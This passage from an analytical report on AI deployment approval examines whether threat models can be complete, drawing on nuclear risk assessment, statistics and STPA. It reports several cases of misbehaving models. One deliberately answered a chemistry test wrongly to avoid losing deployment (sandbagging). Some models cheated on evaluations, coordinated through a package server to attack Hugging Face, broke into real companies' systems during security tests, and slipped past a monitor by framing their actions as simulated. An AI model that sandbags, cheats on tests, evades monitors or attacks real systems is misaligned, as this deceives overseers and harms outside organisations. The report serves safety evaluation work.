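The method also assumes that the test sessions have the same mix of tasks as real use, or differ from it in a known way. Attackers break this assumption on purpose. A string of words might come up in ordinary use once in a trillion sessions, so testers would never see it, but once an attacker finds it and posts it online, a thousand people can use it the same day. Attackers also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign whose first 100 attempts fail but teach the attacker how to write the 101st. Treating the attempts as independent trials would underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in.

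A new model brings a similar problem, because the counts come from the old model and its successor may fail in ways the old one never did. Giving the same model new tools can have the same effect.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good-Turing approach from situations a system has never met to include those it has met too few times to handle reliably. This makes the measure more cautious about ordinary mistakes, where such methods are most useful. A developer can estimate how often a stable model will surprise them when ordinary people use it for ordinary tasks. The estimate does not cover a determined attacker or a model that looks for its own opportunities.

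### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers have faced the same question. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability and consequences of a serious reactor accident, and critics asked how its writers could know they had thought of every accident. In 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review group whose members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety.

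Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and recommended that the Commission use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it had understated the margins of error. They were also unconvinced by its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense", and thought the important question was whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions.

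The group could not agree on whether the study had shown this. In the three years since it came out, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk. The industry also had several hundred reactor-years of experience, enough that signs of any large unlisted danger might have begun to appear. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences could multiply the estimate by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever give high confidence about the sum of so many known and unknown sequences.

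In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The supply of water to its steam generators failed, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling.

Three Mile Island is better evidence that regulators can neglect a danger already on the list than that the list was missing one, as the critics had feared. The Reactor Safety Study had already identified disturbances in normal operation, small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, and the accident involved all three. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not give these risks enough priority.

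Regulators kept using risk assessment, and by 1994 it was an important part of how Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff licensed and regulated plants, according to the commission's *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994). US nuclear guidance now treats completeness as a kind of uncertainty, alongside uncertainty about the model's numbers and structure. It distinguishes risks that analysts knowingly leave out, which they can often estimate roughly, from risks that nobody has thought of. Regulators rely on safety margins and defence in depth to protect against the unforeseen risks. Defence in depth means several layers of protection that can work even if nobody foresaw how the accident would begin.

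AI developers can copy the margins and the layers more easily than the operating record. An operating record puts an upper bound on estimates of the total risk, including the risk from unlisted routes, because an accident counts whether or not anyone predicted it. By the same 3/*n* rule, 300 reactor-years without a meltdown would support a bound of about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. Even that weak bound took decades of running broadly similar machines. AI developers often replace a frontier model within months, and the old model's record is only limited evidence about the new one.

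### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers make the stronger claim that verifying an AI system's safety is mathematically impossible. They usually rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

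The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) starts from Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a perfect safety checker existed, it could determine, for any program, whether that program would ever produce a certain harmful output. For any program X and any input, one could then build a new program that runs X on that input and, if X stops, produces the harmful output. The new program is harmful exactly if X stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether X stops. Turing showed that this is impossible to do for every program and input, so no such checker can exist.

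The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, we can tell that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless without a universal checker. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that the alignment of an arbitrary AI model is undecidable, but points out that engineers can build endlessly many provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. It argues that developers should design alignment in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) goes further, finding that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, such as being moral or contained, and that deciding such questions is not necessarily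 impossible.

The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A language model that must answer within a fixed number of steps has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5000 different inputs of 1,000 fragments each, which is far too many to try. Today's models are hard to check because they are large and difficult to understand, and a theorem about all possible programs adds little to that difficulty.

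Even a perfect checker would leave the threat model incomplete. It could confirm that a model never produces a certain output, but a person would still have to decide which outputs are harmful. Whether an output is harmful depends on facts outside the program, such as who reads it and what they do with it.

### What more resources can buy

An approver with an unlimited budget could start by hiring more experts to find more routes. Comparing their lists would also give a rough estimate of how many routes are missing. Suppose one team lists 50 routes, another independently lists 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 50, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all routes, there are 100 in total, and the two teams, which found 70 between them, missed 30. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But experts who read the same papers tend to think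 of the same routes, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate of missing routes too low. Jackson and colleagues add that people who know both a dangerous field and AI well are very scarce, so for now an approver could hire only a few, whatever its budget.

With more computing power, evaluators can run more test sessions. Ten times as many sessions without a surprise make the upper bound on the rate of surprises ten times lower, but only for the kind of use the sessions represent. Better access to the model lets evaluators try things that attackers cannot, and Barnett and Thiergart's argument about misuse depends on this advantage. More time allows more problems to emerge, but models, users and attackers change in the meantime.

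Help from AI is the most interesting of these because it addresses the worry that AI systems will find routes that people miss. An AI could search for those routes first. The developer then has to choose which AI to use. The developer may have more reason to trust an older model, but that model may overlook routes that the new one would find. If the new model has aims of its own, however, it has a reason to leave some routes out. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that more capable language models, when used to estimate risk, may recognise that they are part of an evaluation and bias their answers. Using several models from different developers would reduce this danger, at least if they do not all miss the same routes.

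All of this would reduce the unmodelled risk, possibly by a lot. For misuse by amateurs, enough effort might make the remaining risk small enough to accept. For autonomous systems, Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough evaluation cannot overcome the limits of the current approach, in which evaluators infer what a model can do from what they see it do. If a search finds nothing new, there may be nothing left to find, or the searchers may have run out of ideas. More effort makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't show that it is true.

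### Ways to depend less on the list

Developers can improve the search for threats by giving it a structure. Wisakanto and colleagues' list of a system's capabilities, knowledge, reach and areas of impact makes assessors consider parts of the system that they might otherwise forget. Chemical engineers use a related technique. They take each quantity in a plant, such as the flow through a pipe, and ask what would happen if there were none of it, or more or less than intended. This works well when the plant has a definite design to deviate from, but a general-purpose model mostly lacks one. Ziosi and colleagues report that lists of risk types reduce blind spots but can give a misleading impression of completeness. Assessors can fill in every heading even if the list omits an important route to harm.

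System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from how a system is controlled instead of from attacks or broken parts. As *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes it, analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which system states could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, through which actions, and with what feedback. Finally, they ask how each control action could be unsafe.

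Take an AI agent that maintains a hospital's patient records, with a monitoring program that can cut off its network access. The analysts would consider four ways for this one action to go wrong:

| Problem with the control action | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not happen | The monitor leaves the agent connected while it sends records to an outsider |
| It happens when it should not | The monitor disconnects the agent halfway through an update, leaving some patients with the wrong medication list |
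| It happens at the wrong time | The monitor disconnects the agent after the records have gone |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The monitor reconnects the agent before staff have found the cause |

Analysts then work out what could cause each case. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. In the hospital, the monitor might correctly check for large transfers but miss the agent sending out records one at a time.

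*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published scenario for keeping an untrusted AI under control. It concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggests using it to complement existing methods or check their coverage. STPA's main attraction here is that analysts can work through every case without guessing what the AI might want. A diagram with 30 control actions, for example, gives 120 cases.

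A threat model can cover everything in a system diagram and still be incomplete, because the diagram may not match the system. A diagram based on the design of OpenAI's test environment would have shown Artifactory as a source of software packages, but the models used it to communicate with one another. STPA's safety rules can also depend on information the developer may not have. Analysts write these rules by restating each hazard as a requirement to prevent it. One rule in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times, which the developer can't ensure without knowing those capabilities.

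Another reply is to list the only channels through which an AI can affect the world, such as the text it shows to users, the commands it runs and the network connections it opens, rather than its possible reasons for using them. Engineers built those channels, so they can list them far more reliably than they can list everything an AI might try to do. A model on a computer with no network connection cannot attack Hugging Face, whatever its goals and however many software flaws it can identify. Other industries have long used strict rules of this kind. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks.

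Closing a channel works much better than watching one. OpenAI's models got out through a connection they were supposed to have, using a flaw nobody knew about. A channel that carries useful work can also carry harm. A user may run the code a model writes or act on its advice, so someone still has to decide whether each output is safe. A developer who covers every channel knows where to look for harm, but recognising it is as hard as before.

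The most successful reply is to give the system a small, closed set of actions. Suppose a bank uses a model to sort incoming letters among 12 departments, and the software around it accepts only a number from 1 to 12. However capable the model is, the only harm it can do through this channel is to send a letter to the wrong department. Each type of letter has one right department and 11 wrong ones, so the bank can consider every possible mistake, such as a fraud report that goes to marketing and sits there for a week, and add a check for the worst ones. The bank would still need to secure the computer that the model runs on, but its list of what the model can do through the intended channel would be complete, because the software enforces it. The bank would need a different argument if it also used the model to answer letters, investigate fraud or move money.

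## What testing adds to a threat model and what it has missed

Most uses of a frontier model give it far more freedom than the bank's letter sorter has. The developer therefore tests the model on the routes to harm that someone has listed. If the model fails the proxy tasks, the developer concludes that it could not do the dangerous ones.

### From a failed task to a safe model

That conclusion requires that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy task, and similarity between the tasks doesn't guarantee this. Suppose evaluators test a model's knowledge of locks to find out whether it could help a burglar. A model that knows nothing about locks may still point out that many people keep a spare key under the doormat. Failing the test rules out useful help only if every way into the house requires knowledge of locks.

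Barnett and Thiergart call this assumption proxy task validity. As with completeness, they think evaluators might be able to justify it for misuse, but they see no clear way to do so for an AI system acting on its own. Such a system might do the dangerous task in a way no human would, without having the skill that the proxy task measures.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to add unacceptable risk, even with no safeguards. The developer starts with the least demanding ways the model could help an attacker. In one example, the model would make a non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding flaws in critical infrastructure. If it cannot do even that, more ambitious attacks should be out of reach too. The developer tests the model on puzzles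 from hacking competitions as a proxy for these attacks, and needs evidence that the puzzles predict real-world skill. Evaluators may be unable to foresee or test for new kinds of attack, so the developer has to watch for those separately after release.

Inferring that a model will fail at hard attacks because it fails at easy ones assumes that models and people find the same things hard. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, gives some reason to doubt this. Irregular sorts its challenges by difficulty, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The differences may be due to chance, and the next model, GPT-6 Astra, did best on the easy challenges. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, failing the easy challenges would have been poor evidence that it would fail the hard ones.

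Real targets can also be easier to break into than those used in tests. In three incidents in 2026, Anthropic's models got into the systems of real organisations using only basic techniques. A low score on a benchmark of difficult software flaws would not have ruled out any of these break-ins.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

A failed task is also weak evidence if the evaluators did not get the best out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of flaw in a benchmark of software flaws. Another team then built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Without any retraining, the same model exploited 71% of those flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. An approver who had relied on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated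 what the model could do.

How much effort evaluators need to put into testing depends on the threat. For misuse, they only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. For an AI acting by itself, they have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell when evaluators have done so.

Evaluators can record how the score changes as they add time, attempts and tools, and stop when it levels off. This is better than stopping at an arbitrary point, but a score that has levelled off with one set of tools may jump with the next, as GPT-4 Turbo's did. Evaluators can also train the model further on the dangerous task, which may reveal an ability it was holding back. This requires training examples, and none exist for a type of flaw that no human has discovered.

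A model can also learn a missing skill during a task from the material it is working with. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task may therefore be closer to completing the whole task than its scores suggest.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-chosen test with plenty of effort behind it can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing.

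Recognising a test affects how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models secretly broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. In the same research, OpenAI's model o3 deliberately gave some wrong answers on a chemistry test after reading that a high score would stop its deployment. This behaviour, which evaluators call sandbagging, is especially a problem for deployment approval because a model passes a test of dangerous knowledge by scoring low.

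Similar results followed in 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that every model tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. When Anthropic questioned its model Claude Mythos 5 about one of the break-ins, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

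These effects can make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves well because it suspects a test, or more dangerous than it is, if it behaves badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In the second case, the test doesn't overstate the danger if the model also mistakes real situations for unreal ones.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that none of these problems arise, and a model goes through a long series of realistic tests without a single failure. Let *p* be its chance of failing each trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

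**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true chance of failure were any higher, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also gives the 3/*n* bounds on new kinds of failure and on reactor meltdowns.

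The same rule applies to a system that runs continuously, with hours in place of trials. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Engineers relying on testing alone would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to support that figure with 95% confidence.

Two papers from 1993 are the classic source of this limit. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also examined an obvious way around it, which is to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions would very rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that such rare failures are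 independent takes about as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid.

Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an approver knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is about 50%. They thought other evidence, such as a careful design process or a good record with similar programs, would help but could not establish extremely low failure rates, even combined with testing, because the approver would have to be nearly certain of the program's safety before the tests began.

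Unlike the aircraft engineers of 1993, an AI developer can run a great many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. The cost would be enormous, but the bigger problem is that the trials would not be independent.

Copies of a model share the same weights, so they also share the same blind spots. Suppose evaluators run 100 scenarios 100 times each and see no failures. If they count this as 10,000 independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. But if a model that fails in a given scenario fails there nearly every time, the repeats add almost nothing. The evaluators have in effect run only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3%.

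Copies can also influence one another, as OpenAI's models did when they coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board. If a model can recognise tests, every trial has the same bias, and running more trials cannot average it out.

### How quickly results expire

A test result also applies only to the model tested. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

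AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while the two newer OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 11 out of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

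AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result therefore overstates what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra against a company with an alert security team. It is still strong evidence of the model's ability. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 independent runs mean, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on this network is above about 78%. The runs don't show the upper limit of what the model can do, because it solved the hardest network AISI had.

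The running times show how much elicitation matters. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. If AISI had stopped every run after 15 hours, it would have recorded at least half of them as failures. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours.

Irregular found a similar jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded on 63% of Irregular's easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

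An approver who accepted GPT-5.6 Sol because it could not break into a well-defended network would have needed a new argument within months. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, and AISI's results support that rating. The developer of such a model can no longer argue that it is too weak to be dangerous, so the case for releasing it has to depend on safeguards.

### A danger that OpenAI knew about and did not test

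A model may cause harm after passing review because nobody thought of the route to that harm, because people knew about the route but never tested for it, or because they knew about it and guarded it badly. Only the first case directly supports the argument that threat models cannot be shown to be complete.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the roll-out. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together these changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

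The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the test scores and the users' response, and later described this as the wrong call.

OpenAI had foreseen this danger. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's guidelines told its models to avoid it, so a longer list of threats would not have given OpenAI a sycophancy test. A rule that gave weight to the testers' unease might have stopped the release, and OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when the quantitative results are good.

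### Break-ins during security tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own security evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in which Anthropic's models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Another company, Irregular, had built the test environments for all four. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open without either company knowing.

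Anyone who builds a sealed test environment knows that it might leak, so this part of the failure was foreseen, but it was badly guarded against. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every connection beforehand, watching the logs in real time or reviewing past transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

The models' behaviour is harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the name of the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation while publishing malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real.

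Anthropic at first blamed the incidents more on the test set-up than on the models. In September, after rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents, it judged them more harshly. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped in the original incident but continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

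Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It had described milder forms of both problems in its published reports on earlier models. But it had never tested models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. Whether this route to harm was foreseen depends on how specifically one describes it. The general danger could be called foreseen but untested. The exact combination could be called unforeseen, since Anthropic says its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents.

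The four incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Anthropic then simulated the conditions behind the most serious incident and ran Mythos 5 in the simulation 150 times. The model did something severely harmful in 82% of those runs. The one-in-69-million rate is an average over all the transcripts, most of which gave the model no opportunity to do such harm, so it is almost no guide to how the model behaves when it has one.

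The 82% needs some caution too. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in about a third of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. It is hard to tell from these results how often they would do the same to a real target.

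As with GPT-4o, there was a faint warning before the release. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without those exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now believes that removing the exercises was a mistake. Both companies had clear evidence that users would like the model but only weak evidence that something was wrong with it.

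Anthropic had switched off cyber safeguards that might have stopped the incidents, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

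Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta said that a configuration mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in an outside service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular called it the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had already disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026).

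Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's statement that the model mistook the companies for authorised targets and stopped when it worked out that they were real. Irregular, which ran the test, said that a fictional company's name overlapped with a real internet domain and that some test environments were online by accident. In both the Meta and Google cases, the risk from the test environment, at least, seems to have been foreseen but badly guarded against.

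Google does not regard its model's behaviour as misalignment. Anthropic also began with an explanation based mainly on the test set-up, and abandoned it only after weeks of experiments on the models. It is encouraging that Gemini stopped, but we would want to know how often it stops when rerun from the same point.

AISI had its own incident in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to see whether people could misuse them for attacks. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and raised the alarm only a week after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. AISI documented 19 actions aimed at compromising real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during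 testing* (2026). AISI knew that the models could reach outsiders, so this was also a known danger with weak protection.

Models can also do damage without hacking. In October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Anthropic's models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that the danger was foreseeable and poorly guarded against. An agent with live access to websites can submit forms on them, and cutting off that access prevents false police tips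 even if nobody had thought of them in particular.

### Why unforeseen failures may be missing

Hardly any of these failures followed a route that nobody had thought of. The closest case is probably the OpenAI models' use of Artifactory to exchange messages, and even that had begun two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Companies certainly need to test and guard against the routes they already know about. But these cases are a poor guide to how common unforeseen routes are, so they don't show that incomplete threat models are a minor problem.

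The recorded failures are only those that somebody noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not detected the intrusions themselves, and Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. People search for the kinds of failure they already have in mind. Anthropic's large scan, for example, began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a harm that needed no connection. Unforeseen failures are therefore the most likely to be missing from the record.

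There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the only AI labs not to have disclosed a security lapse. But much of the sample reflects the mistakes of a single supplier, Irregular, whose test environments Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used.

Nobody knows how many dangers testing has caught, because when evaluators find a problem and the developer fixes it before release, there is usually no incident to report. Without a count of those cases, nobody can work out how often review fails. The break-ins happened during testing, with safeguards off, so they are better evidence of how companies approve models for internal use than of how they approve public releases. GPT-4o is the only case here in which the developer had to withdraw a public release.

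Finally, a danger is easier to call foreseeable after it has happened. Investigators can usually find a report, a meeting or a milder example that pointed to it, but they seldom count the other warnings from the same period that came to nothing. An approver has to choose in advance which warnings to test, on a limited budget, so a danger listed among several hundred may get no more attention than one that nobody wrote down.

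## How much risk an approver accepts and who must prove it

Anyone who approves a frontier model accepts some risk, because no threat model or test can reduce it to zero. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies were approving models without stating how likely or severe a harm they would accept. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and ships have had to be more explicit, and an AI approver could borrow from their standards.

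### Standards from other industries

A risk threshold is a fixed limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear industry has two limits for the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

How strict a risk limit is depends on its unit and on how many dangers it covers, as well as on the number. A model that handles a billion sessions a year could meet a limit of one disaster per billion sessions, which sounds as strict as the aviation rule, and still cause a disaster every year on average. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total. An AI developer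 that allowed 1 in 10,000 for each of ten dangers would be accepting about 1 in 1,000 overall. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers tend to judge each danger separately and often don't say how they would combine them.

Regulators differ widely in how much risk they accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

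Many industries, like the UK nuclear industry, set two limits on risk and require operators to make any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Its expected benefit is 0.00002 × $100 billion, or $2 million a year. If it costs $4 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But an approver who considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, here $6 million, would require it. Critics find ALARP vague and say it can lead to harmful caution and hold back innovation.

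Under a cost-benefit standard, the approver accepts a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Few regulators weigh the two systematically, but maritime regulators did. They applied aviation's ratio of risk to benefit to ships, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms cannot be quantified.

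An approver can also compare a new system with existing ones. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art.

Each standard needs something different from the threat model:

| Standard | Approve if | What the threat model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | total risk ≤ limit | An upper bound on total risk |
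| ALARP | risk is below the upper limit, and each remaining safeguard costs more than *k* × the expected harm it prevents | The harm that each safeguard would prevent |
| Cost-benefit | expected benefit > expected harm | The probability and cost of every harm, in the same unit as the benefits |
| Comparison | new risk ≤ existing risk | The difference between the two systems |

(*k* is the factor at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, which was 3 in the example.)

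A route to harm missing from the threat model makes the total risk look too low, which undermines both the fixed threshold and the cost-benefit calculation. Under ALARP, it also makes general safeguards such as monitoring look less valuable than they are, because the calculation omits the unforeseen attacks they would stop. Comparison is least affected if both systems share the missing route, because the error largely cancels out. But a frontier model is often worth releasing because it can do something its predecessors could not, and the error from missing the routes this creates does not cancel out. Murray and colleagues also note that scenarios in which an AI escapes control have no baseline in a world without AI.

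Developers have begun to state this dependence openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of eight numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models.

### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of these standards. A test score is much easier to obtain than an estimate of the probability of a disaster, but it leaves out how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

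Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. The approver sets a limit on risk, builds a threat model, and uses it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. In a hypothetical example, the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model leads to a successful biological attack, and ten groups attempt one each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 10,000. If experts judge that a model scoring 60% on a laboratory test would give that much help, the capability threshold is 60%, or lower if the approver wants a safety margin. If there are really 50 such groups, the same score carries five times the risk, so the threshold can become too lax even if the model doesn't change.

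Starting from risk lets an approver judge different threats by the same standard. The approver can measure the harm from both cyber attacks and biological weapons in deaths or dollars, but nobody can tell whether a given hacking score indicates as much danger as a given biology score. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

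The company then has a reason to produce low estimates instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to skew the total. They consider risk estimates too unreliable to settle decisions, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them. This seems sensible, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty, because experts who disagree tenfold about the risk will also disagree about where to set the capability threshold.

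The EU's Code of Practice calls for a safety margin to cover such uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave it out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company frameworks also differ in how often they require tests and in what happens when safeguards fall short. Some frameworks include deleting the model, while others include only pausing its development.

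### The problem with marginal risk

Companies often judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds over a baseline, so the choice of baseline can decide the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available and so rises with every release.

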